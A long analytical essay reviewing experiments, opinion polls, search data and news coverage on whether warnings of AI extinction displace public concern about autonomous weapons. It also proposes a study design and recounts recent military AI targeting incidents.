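The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is practically the same as 0.049, which would have counted as significant. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, but its estimate was imprecise. Calculated from the published figures, the plausible range in Study 3 runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but compatible with a smaller one. The studies also differed in ways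 that might have affected the results. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while participants in Study 3 rated them all.

The impact question may also be a poor measure. People rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate harms. This is a strange answer from anyone picturing human extinction, so people may have been expressing a general feeling about AI rather than comparing the size of the harms.

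### How far the result reaches

Hoes and Gilardi name bias, misinformation and job losses as immediate harms, and their article does not mention autonomous weapons. They put the full list of statements in separate preanalysis plans, so the article alone does not show whether any statement concerned weapons. Even if one did, the published results group immediate harms together, so steady concern about jobs could hide a fall in concern about weapons.

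Yet Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that talk of rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from other problems, including "military misuse of AI". Hoes and Gilardi tested only members of the public, and only their reactions to a few minutes of reading. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

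*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further, calling the finding "rather definitive" and saying that existential headlines had clearly increased concern about immediate harms. The adjusted figures support that claim only for Study 1. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for scepticism about AI hype, responded to the paper by admitting to having been wrong about distraction, but had changed position more than a year earlier. The post quotes Narayanan's distinction between distraction in individual opinion, which the experiments test, and distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy. Narayanan doubts the second kind too, because the AI safety and AI ethics camps have benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order. But that is weak evidence about weapons, because the order did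 little about military targeting.

One commenter on the post thought the result might hold for people with a superficial interest in AI but not for committed members of either camp, some of whom openly dismiss the other side's worries. Another pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi had not tested whether reading about present harms reduces concern about extinction.

Public debate has also changed since the experiments. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described a debate that had spread well beyond specialists, and listed estimates such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Two years of repeated warnings might reduce worry about present harms even though reading five headlines did not. The warnings also make the experiment harder to repeat, because a control group recruited now would already have heard them.

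### Newer experiments

Longer reading can change opinions a good deal. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One passage warned that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The data fitted a change in the first opinion about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in the second 37 times better (these ratios are Bayes factors).

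They also asked who was to blame when AI caused harm, a question related to the accountability gap. Participants read short cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility. The data fitted no change in the blame placed on humans better than a change, by a factor of about five for users and three for developers. So these readers did not start to excuse the humans involved, although a chatbot's mistake about opening hours is very different from a drone attack. For concern about jobs, the data also fitted no change better, by a factor of seven.

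This is modest evidence that reading about catastrophe doesn't displace worry about present harms, because people became gloomier about AI in general without becoming less concerned about jobs. But the catastrophe packet was a side test in a study of human-like descriptions of AI, and Hou and colleagues compared its readers only with their own earlier answers. On some topics, including blame and safety testing, people answered different questions before and after reading, always in the same order, so part of any change could be due to the questions. None of the questions was about weapons.

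Warnings seem to affect newcomers most. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. People chose to attend, so they were probably more open to the argument than most. The survey questions covered extinction and its priority, not present harms. If people worry less about present harms only after they are convinced of the risk of catastrophe, researchers should look for that effect in audiences like this one.

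Most people may never worry enough about AI catastrophe for it to distract them from present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Respondents saw four of the 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction drew modest interest, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The six themes tested did not include autonomous weapons.

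Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign groups and want to find messages that mobilise people, so they have a practical reason to report honestly which messages fail. But their method cannot test whether worry about catastrophe displaces worry about present harms, because it makes people choose between messages, and one can gain only if another loses. Their results do suggest that extinction draws little public attention compared with other concerns. Campaigners against autonomous weapons may lose more public attention to worries about jobs and children than to worries about extinction.

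*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment in which people read a scenario where national security advisers saw a plausible existential threat and urged an immediate military strike. These readers put the chance that the United States and China would agree not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons at 48%, against 39% in the control group. The combined result across four questions was only just significant (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence that frightening scenarios can make arms control seem more achievable, but 38% of the readers also authorised the strike.

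The other study is a survey, not an experiment. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) questioned 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. The researchers expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less willing to accept its military use, but found the reverse. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, after allowing for other attitudes. Perceived risk was also positively associated with support for an AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who find AI dangerous also find it powerful, and do not want their country to be without it.

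That would fit the worry of *Nature*'s editors that warnings of AI catastrophe feed an arms race, but the survey cannot show that warnings cause support for autonomous weapons. Its risk scale also combines existential threats with unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and manipulation of voters. The survey is still a reason for experiments to measure worry and support separately, since a frightened reader may become both more worried about autonomous weapons and more supportive of buying them.

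### A direct test for autonomous weapons

The reported results of these experiments don't show whether catastrophic warnings change concern about autonomous weapons. A direct test could use Hoes and Gilardi's basic design but with whole articles. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that used whole articles, giving 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three on AI risk, each with a different emotional tone.

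It would need four groups, each reading an article of the same length:

- an ordinary article about AI, such as its use in weather forecasting
- a warning of extinction that does not mention weapons
- a warning of extinction in which an arms race and autonomous weapons lead to the disaster
- a report on the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

The first group is a better comparison than people who read nothing, because it separates the effect of reading about catastrophe from the effect of thinking about AI. Comparing it with the second group tests displacement. The third group matters because "doom", as Axios points out, covers everything from people weaponising AI to machines escaping control, and a warning might raise concern if it mentions weapons and lower it if it doesn't. The fourth group tests the questions. If people who have just read about three civilians killed by a drone are no more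 worried than people who read about the weather, the questions are not sensitive enough to detect an effect.

Afterwards, everyone would rate from 1 to 10 how much they worry that nobody will be held responsible for a wrongful attack, that targeting errors will mostly harm certain groups, and that governments will use force more readily. Using the average of the three ratings as the main outcome would avoid most of the problem of testing several outcomes. Researchers could add the six questions that Jungherr and colleagues used to measure support for military AI, but should report the question on fully autonomous lethal force separately, since people judge it more harshly than the rest.

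Participants give up nothing when they give ratings, so the test should also involve money. Each participant could receive a $3 bonus to keep or to give to a campaign against autonomous weapons, an organisation working on extinction risk, or both. If people gave less to the weapons campaign after the extinction warning, that would be displacement, and if they gave more, it would be reinforcement, regardless of the campaign's share of total gifts.

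The number of people the test needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. The table assumes that answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the ten-point scale and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 0.05 threshold.

| Smallest difference to detect | In standard deviations | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.2 | 393 | 1,572 |
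| 0.25 points | 0.1 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 0.125 points | 0.05 | 6,280 | 25,120 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A difference of 0.25 points seems a reasonable target, since one article is unlikely to move people by much more. Researchers should also plan to test whether any effect is smaller than 0.25 points in either direction, because failing to find a difference would not show that there is none. That test takes about 1,710 people per group if the true effect is zero, or roughly 7,000 in all. Researchers could repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasts. If a quarter of the participants dropped out, the study would need to start with about 9,100.

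Attention checks should come before the articles. Hou and colleagues excluded people who did badly on reading questions asked after the articles, and lost 19% of one group but only 3% of the group that read about catastrophe. Such uneven losses can make groups differ for reasons unrelated to what they read. All four groups should also answer on the same days, so that news from a war reaches them equally.

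This test would still measure only the public. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested ways to engage politicians. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators' offices about AI policy. Compared with emails that only described the organisation, emails with a story raised engagement by 34%, and emails with expert information raised it by 28%. Legislators responded as much to ethical arguments as to economic ones. This was true of both parties, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a summary of the study.

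Researchers could adapt the experiment to autonomous weapons by sending some offices a warning of extinction and others a neutral message about AI, then offering all of them a briefing on autonomous weapons. State legislators have little say over weapons, so the emails would have to go to national parliaments, which have far fewer members. With 1,000 offices in two equal groups, and 10% of the neutral group accepting the briefing, the experiment could reliably detect only a rise to about 16% or a fall to about 5%. It could miss smaller changes, which matter because a few committee members can decide whether a parliament discusses autonomous weapons.

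## What does the public think of autonomous weapons, and does frightening language change it?

Pollsters found that most people opposed autonomous weapons a decade before warnings that AI could cause human extinction became common in newspapers. Polls with many different wordings and sponsors have also found majorities opposed. The size of the majority depends heavily on what pollsters tell people about the weapons' usefulness and accuracy. In the few tests so far, calling the weapons robots has made almost no difference.

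### Polls before the warnings

*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran it for academic research soon after campaigners launched a campaign for a ban. Carpenter's longer account in openDemocracy, *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?*, reports that 55% opposed the weapons (nearly 40% of the whole sample strongly), 26% supported them and 18% were unsure. It also reports that 53% backed the campaign.

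Soldiers, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and active-duty troops opposed them most. The most common reason for supporting the weapons was that they would protect American troops, though Carpenter had sorted only about half of the written answers at that point.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, paid the polling company Ipsos for a series of online surveys. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), Ipsos told people that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and that these differ from present-day drones. In January 2017, 56% opposed the weapons and 24% did not. The split was 61% to 22% in late 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use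 of* (2019), and 61% to 21% in the last round, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The last round covered 20,505 people in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021.

These averages hide large differences between countries. In the 2018 round, half of Indians and 41% of Israelis supported the weapons, while 78% of Turks opposed them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that only 18 of the 28 national samples in the last round represented the general population. The others over-represented richer people with internet access.

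The sponsor wanted a ban, and mentioning a UN review may itself suggest that something is wrong with the weapons. But Carpenter had found a similar majority in America in a survey that no campaign paid for. Support for a treaty looks even higher. In October 2019 YouGov ran another poll for the campaign in ten EU countries, and 73% of respondents agreed that their government should work towards an international ban, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020).

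### Polls from 2025 and 2026

In late February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded wider military access to Anthropic's AI models. The company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in early March. Pollsters became interested in autonomous weapons again, and polls from 2025 allow some comparison.

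Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. Vigers and Lall report the results in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, and Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) gives the dates and sample. The University of Maryland conducted the survey reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues was part of a Bavarian research institute's annual study of digital life.

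Two Washington organisations hired the same polling company, Morning Consult, within a fortnight of each other. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) comes from ITIF, a think tank that is usually wary of regulating technology, and *National Tracking Poll* (2026) comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI rules. Quinnipiac University, which runs its own polls by telephone, published *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March.

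| Poll | Dates | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 25 April to 5 May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | America developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 48% oppose, 39% support |
| Program for Public Consultation | 30 July to 7 August 2025 | 1,202 US adults | America working for a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons | 74% in favour |
| Jungherr and colleagues | January 2026 | 9,000 adults in nine countries | An AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention | Average above the midpoint of the scale everywhere except Britain |
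| ITIF | 25 February 2026 | 1,976 US adults | AI-controlled weapons | 21% would develop and deploy them, 49% would only research them, 13% would do neither |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6 to 8 March 2026 | 2,200 US adults | AI weapons deciding on their own to take a life | 57% against, 29% for |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19 to 23 March 2026 | 1,397 US adults | The military using AI to select targets | 51% oppose, 36% support |

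Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. Quinnipiac's wording also covers decision-support software. Jungherr and colleagues asked how appropriate a defensive system that attacks "enemy units on the battlefield" was, without mentioning civilians. Respondents in all nine countries still rated it lowest of the six military uses of AI listed.

The question in the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation was flawed because it was a yes-or-no question that people had to answer by agreeing or disagreeing. In the same poll, 73% wanted a law or policy requiring a human to approve lethal force, and only 12% opposed one. Many of the 29% who apparently accepted machines deciding to kill therefore did not oppose human approval when asked about it directly. ITIF's poll found that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision. The two sponsors have different politics,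 so the similarity of their results is a good reason to believe them.

The Maryland survey is the only one here that repeats an earlier question after 2023. Support for a treaty fell from 81% in March 2024 to 74% in August 2025. Warnings of AI catastrophe could have caused this fall by drawing attention away from autonomous weapons, but so could the spread of drones in Ukraine or fear of China. The survey also used panels of volunteers, whose makeup may have changed between the two rounds. Ipsos' series stopped before the extinction warnings began, so it can't show whether they affected support.

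Nobody can cleanly measure how the Anthropic dispute changed opinion, because no poll had asked the same questions just before it. It probably had little effect, since 56% of the people in ITIF's poll had heard little or nothing about it. Voters did split by party over whether a company may refuse the Pentagon. *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters that the polling company Change Research ran from 8 to 12 March, found 78% of Democrats on Anthropic's side and 62% of Republicans on Hegseth's. The parties disagreed much less about whether a machine may kill. In ITIF's poll, 81% of each wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force.

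### Do frightening words make people more afraid?

Critics of the ban campaign accused it of scaring the public with talk of killer robots. Carpenter tested for this in the 2013 survey. Half of the sample answered a question about "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". When asked whether they supported the campaign, half read "autonomous weapons" and half read "killer robots". Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, that the wording made almost no difference and that any difference was within the survey's margin of error. The test also found no sign that the label "killer robots" made a serious subject sound silly, as a reader of the blog suggested it might.

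Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, not because of the name. The result makes it hard to believe that campaigners invented the opposition. But with 500 people in each half, a survey like this can easily miss a gap smaller than about six percentage points. Both versions also described the frightening part, a machine deciding whom to kill.

Young and Carpenter (2018) asked 1,000 Americans which films and programmes they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, including several that featured killer robots. A random half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that robots would already be on their minds, and the rest answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter report on Good Authority, a political science site for the public, that the order had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched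 a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if the film questions came first.

Only the keenest fans reacted this way, and few people mentioned films when they explained their views in their own words. The link between watching science fiction and opposing autonomous weapons is also only a correlation, since people chose for themselves what to watch. Young and Carpenter describe the wording test as a follow-up to an earlier exploratory analysis, so their null result on "killer robots" may not be independent evidence.

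These tests are a poor guide to the effect of extinction warnings. A reminder of *The Terminator* is much weaker than an argument, from people who build AI, that the technology may kill everyone. The closest poll to a test of such an argument is the Maryland survey, in which people read a case for a treaty that included the risk of the weapons getting out of control. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for a treaty convincing, while 60% to 64% found the opposing arguments convincing. Everyone read both sides, so the survey does not show how many people changed their minds because of either.

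Fear of other countries has a clearer effect. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations were developing autonomous weapons first, support for America doing so rose from 39% to 53%, and strong support roughly doubled to 25%. Gallup asked the same people both questions, which may have encouraged some to change their answer, but 14 points is a large shift. The shift is also in the direction *Nature*'s editors feared, since warnings about AI that focus on foreign rivals could make the weapons more popular.

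### What changes people's minds

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether favorable descriptions of the weapons raised Americans' support for them in an online experiment, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Support was 61% when the description said the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives, and 41% when it presented them as offensive weapons that worked no better, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). This 20-point gap is much bigger than any effect of the label "killer robots". The participants were a convenience sample, though Horowitz's baseline group resembled Carpenter's.

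Carpenter and Horowitz then argued about what the result meant for the law. The Martens Clause, part of the laws of war, says that the "dictates of the public conscience" still protect people in cases treaties don't cover. Human Rights Watch had cited public revulsion as evidence that autonomous weapons offend that conscience. Horowitz thought it was too early to say so if a little information could change people's answers. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) and in comments under Horowitz's reply, Carpenter objected that the experiment amounted to "asking people to turn their consciences off", since it left out harm to civilians and the long-term effects on war.

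Horowitz replied that this was deliberate. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, so the useful test was whether a favourable description could overcome that opposition. Like Horowitz, I would expect descriptions of the weapons' failures to increase opposition, but the 2016 experiment did not include any.

For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022. Each participant read one of five versions of a scenario in which a UN-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria finds a suspected training camp in a village. Participants then chose whether the commander should send a drone controlled by a pilot or one that picks its own target.

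| What the story added | Effect on choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% chose it |
| Both drones are equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents | The odds doubled, to roughly 13% of people |
| The same, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | No significant change from equal risk |
| The piloted drone is somewhat more likely to make that mistake | The odds rose tenfold from equal risk, to roughly 60% |
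| The piloted drone is much more likely to make it | No significant further change |

The percentages after the first row are approximate, calculated from the published odds ratios. They suggest most people will accept the machine if it makes fewer mistakes than a pilot, but not if it makes just as many. In a separate survey, 300 people who read the basic story guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% chance of hitting the wrong target and the piloted one 37%. So people tend to assume the machine is less accurate, but telling them the risks were equal persuaded only a few to accept it.

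Accountability had no measurable effect, which is surprising because 53% of the weapons' opponents in the last Ipsos poll chose "unaccountable" as a reason, while 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill and 42% feared technical failure. In the American experiment, 57% of a further sample agreed that it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. But people who thought so were no less likely to choose that drone, and participants seldom mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice in their own words. People seem to recognise the accountability gap when a pollster names it, but not to give it much weight. Rosendorf and colleagues concede that a single sentence promising that officers would answer for mistakes may also have been too little to reassure anyone.

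None of these experiments tests targeting bias. They vary how many civilians a drone is likely to misidentify, but not which civilians. A respondent who accepts a drone that makes fewer mistakes overall might reject it on learning that nearly all the people it misidentifies are young men from one ethnic group.

There is also little evidence on how the public views the concern that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for using force. Rosendorf and colleagues asked one sample about "force restraint", which did not predict the choice of drone, but that analysis included only about 160 people. Nobody asked whether the weapons would make a government more willing to go to war. Protecting troops was the main reason supporters gave in 2013 and part of the description that received 61% support in Horowitz's study. This is awkward for campaigners, because protecting troops is also the reason governments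 may fight more readily with machines.

Some people still have moral objections to autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, distinguish people who reject the weapons on principle from people whose opposition depends on results such as the protection of civilians. Jungherr and colleagues found that those who object on principle were less willing to accept the fully autonomous defence system, but hardly differed from others on military AI in general. Most of this research is American. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* presents a newer experiment in several countries and points out that earlier experiments also often used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval.

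### Autonomous weapons beside other fears about AI

ITIF's poll found that 54% of Americans were "very concerned" about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. About as many were very concerned about each of the other five worries on the list, from misinformation to foreign military AI, with figures between 53% and 56%. The list did not include extinction.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September after a summer of warnings about rogue AI, found that 38% of people were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The gap between this 38% and Morning Consult's 54% for autonomous weapons doesn't show that people worry more about the weapons, because Quinnipiac polled by telephone and Morning Consult online, seven months apart. Even Morning Consult's two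 polls, which were less than two weeks apart and worded differently, differed by six points on how many people were very concerned about government surveillance.

Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Autonomous weapons could fit either answer, because a government launches them and the machine then picks the victim.

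None of these polls shows whether the same people fear both extinction and autonomous weapons. Jungherr and colleagues come closest, since their scale of perceived AI risk includes an existential threat, but they compared it with support for military AI rather than worry about it. Asking every respondent about both fears would show whether they are correlated, but it would be easy to read too much into the result.

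Suppose four people rate both worries from 1 to 10, before and after a year of extinction warnings.

| Person | Extinction, before | Weapons, before | Extinction, after | Weapons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

In both years, people who worry more about extinction also worry more about weapons, and the correlation is perfect. Yet between the two years, everyone's worry about extinction rose by two points while their worry about weapons fell by one. If the warnings caused both changes, they displaced concern about weapons, even though a poll taken in either year would have suggested the opposite. Some people are more anxious than others, or more distrustful of technology, and this is enough to make the two worries correlate.

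A negative correlation would be just as ambiguous. Young Americans are far more hostile to military AI than older ones. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Generation Z opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while the oldest generation narrowly supported it. If older people worried more about extinction, the two worries would be negatively correlated even if neither affected the other.

A positive correlation between fear of extinction and worry about autonomous weapons would still be evidence against the idea that people who fear extinction have no worry left for anything else. It would also suggest that campaigners against autonomous weapons might find supporters among those people. To learn whether one worry reduces the other, a pollster would have to question the same people repeatedly and see whether those whose fear of extinction grew most became less worried about weapons than the rest.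 Even then, a war could change both worries at once, so the random assignment that Hoes and Gilardi used remains the better test.

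## What have search interest, news coverage and funding followed?

Searches, newspaper articles and grants show what people pay attention to without a pollster raising the subject, so they are closer than polls to what critics mean when they call extinction talk a distraction. The records are patchy, and the only known estimate of how extinction warnings affected interest in autonomous weapons uses data that end in late 2023.

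### Google searches in 2023

Erich Grunewald made that estimate after months of people confidently asserting or denying the distraction claim without checking it. Grunewald works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

The estimate uses Google search data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model. In the model, general interest in AI affects searches for existential risk and for every other AI topic, and interest in existential risk can raise or lower searches for the other topics. Anything else that affects searches, such as a court case or a war, counts as an unobserved cause, and the model assumes that the unobserved causes behind different topics are unrelated.

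Controlling for general interest in AI keeps people's new curiosity about it from looking like an effect of the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT explains both the boom in AI and much of the fear of it.

Grunewald measures everything in standard deviations, which reflect how much interest in a topic usually varies. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations moves a topic from its middle level of interest to about its 62nd percentile. The table shows the effects of a one-standard-deviation rise in searches for existential risk. The last column compares interest after the warnings of spring 2023 with interest between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings.

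| Search topic | Estimated effect of existential-risk interest | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

In the weapons row, the warnings' apparent small positive effect on searches can be consistent with the later fall in searches, because the two columns measure different things. The effect column shows whether people searched more for weapons when they were searching unusually often for extinction, given their general interest in AI. The last column shows only that weapons searches were lower later than earlier, whatever the reason. Searches could have risen a little during the warnings and still ended lower because something that had kept them high before had passed.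 One possibility is a burst of official activity early in 2023, when the Pentagon revised its policy on autonomous weapons and the Netherlands hosted an international summit on military AI.

The fall is hard to explain even with the low end of the interval. If each extra standard deviation of interest in extinction lowered weapons searches by 0.16, a drop of 0.5 would require interest in extinction to stay about three standard deviations higher on average. But Grunewald found that interest in extinction had fallen back after the spring.

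Both numbers are still weak evidence. The before-and-after comparison has no control group. The two columns also have little to do with each other. For copyright, the model estimates that the warnings reduced searches, yet actual searches rose more than for any other topic in the table. Grunewald gives that row little weight, since most interest in copyright has nothing to do with AI. Grunewald also concedes that the model's assumption about unobserved causes is false. For example, a widely read article about an AI arms race might lead people to look up both extinction and weapons, and the model would treat the extra weapons searches as an effect of extinction talk.

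Grunewald also ran a check that raises further doubt about the method. Interest in extinction should increase searches for well-known people who warn about it, and the model gives positive effects for most of them, such as 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But it gives only 0.1, the same figure as for autonomous weapons, for Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose article in Time calling for an end to advanced AI development was part of the 2023 wave. It is hard to believe that the warnings increased searches for autonomous weapons only as much as for one of the most outspoken people issuing them, so the method is probably too crude to separate small effects from moderate ones.

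Grunewald also lists autonomous weapons among the topics that had been gaining interest since the spring, which seems to conflict with the fall of 0.5. Searches may have dipped and then partly recovered. The search term, "lethal autonomous weapons", is a phrase diplomats use, so the measure may miss people who typed "killer robots".

Critics of doom talk also gained attention in the same period. Meredith Whittaker, who later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, complained in June 2023 that an "adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention. Searches for her rose by 0.6 standard deviations and searches for the AI Now Institute by 0.9, and her Twitter following jumped around the time the warnings spread. In the model, interest in extinction accounts for almost none of the rise in searches. These critics were prominent for many reasons besides military AI, so their larger audience did not necessarily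 hear much about weapons.

### What newspapers wrote about

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the whole 2023 wave. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that described harms from AI and label each with one or more types of harm.

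| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles that described harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, mainly lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, mainly privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 of the 42,853 articles on AI that the researchers read in full, or under 3%. Right-leaning outlets raised it in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. These shares are small for a subject said to crowd out others. However, paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from collecting nearly three quarters of the articles they wanted, and newspapers that charge readers may have covered extinction differently.

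The table has no row for autonomous weapons. An AI that escapes control and starts a nuclear war counts as an existential harm, while a chatbot that explains how to make a biological weapon counts as a content safety problem. Articles about drones may fall under the six of twelve types that Allaham and colleagues left out because GPT-4o did not recognise them reliably enough. Even with a row for autonomous weapons, a single figure for nearly three years could not show whether coverage of one harm displaced coverage of another.

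*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares newspapers with academic research and finds that journalists lean towards tangible social harms. Misuse by malicious actors ranked second among the risks in the news and third in research papers. That category comes from a list by MIT researchers and groups weapons with fraud, surveillance and disinformation, so its ranking doesn't show how much attention weapons received.

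*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), an analysis of the wording of news stories, finds that the language of warning took up a much larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT appeared. Writers also mentioned "AI risks" and "AI dangers" more often without saying which ones they meant. Such vague warnings might make readers uneasy about AI without telling them anything about targeting, so an increase in them need not help campaigners against autonomous weapons, though it doesn't obviously hurt them either.

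Nobody seems to have compared coverage of weapons during the 2023 and autumn 2026 waves. The best substitute is to look at which incidents put military AI in the news, and when.

### Four incidents

| Incident | When it happened | When the role of AI became news | Extinction warnings at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender target lists in Gaza | Late 2023 | April 2024 | Ten months after the 2023 statement |
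| Minab school strike | 28 February 2026 | Within a month | Before the summer's warnings |
| False report on a Chinese ship | Spring 2026 | 18 September 2026 | Near their height |
| Drone killings in Zaporizhzhia | 6 July 2026 | 24 August 2026 | Shortly before September's wave |

The Gaza story came from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. Luke Moffett, who has written a book on military AI, recounts what they said in *Faster, not wiser* (2026). Besides the 20-second checks, the officers described a database of some 37,000 potential targets and rules that accepted significant numbers of civilian deaths in a strike on one senior militant. The Israeli military disputes their account, and outsiders cannot check the error rate they gave.

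Nobody seriously disputes that the Minab site had once been military and that the American records were out of date. According to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

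People disagree about how far AI was to blame. Moffett reports that officials blamed outdated targeting data and not the technology. A later account in 凤凰网 says some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence. Each organisation expected the other to check, which is a more ordinary accountability gap than the one Sparrow described in 2007, where the machine makes its own choices.

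The story of the Chinese ship is the least certain of the four. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but called off the operation after officials found that an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not specify what the ship was really carrying. Central Command did not immediately comment. One source said the report had "almost started a war", but outsiders cannot judge how close the boarding came.

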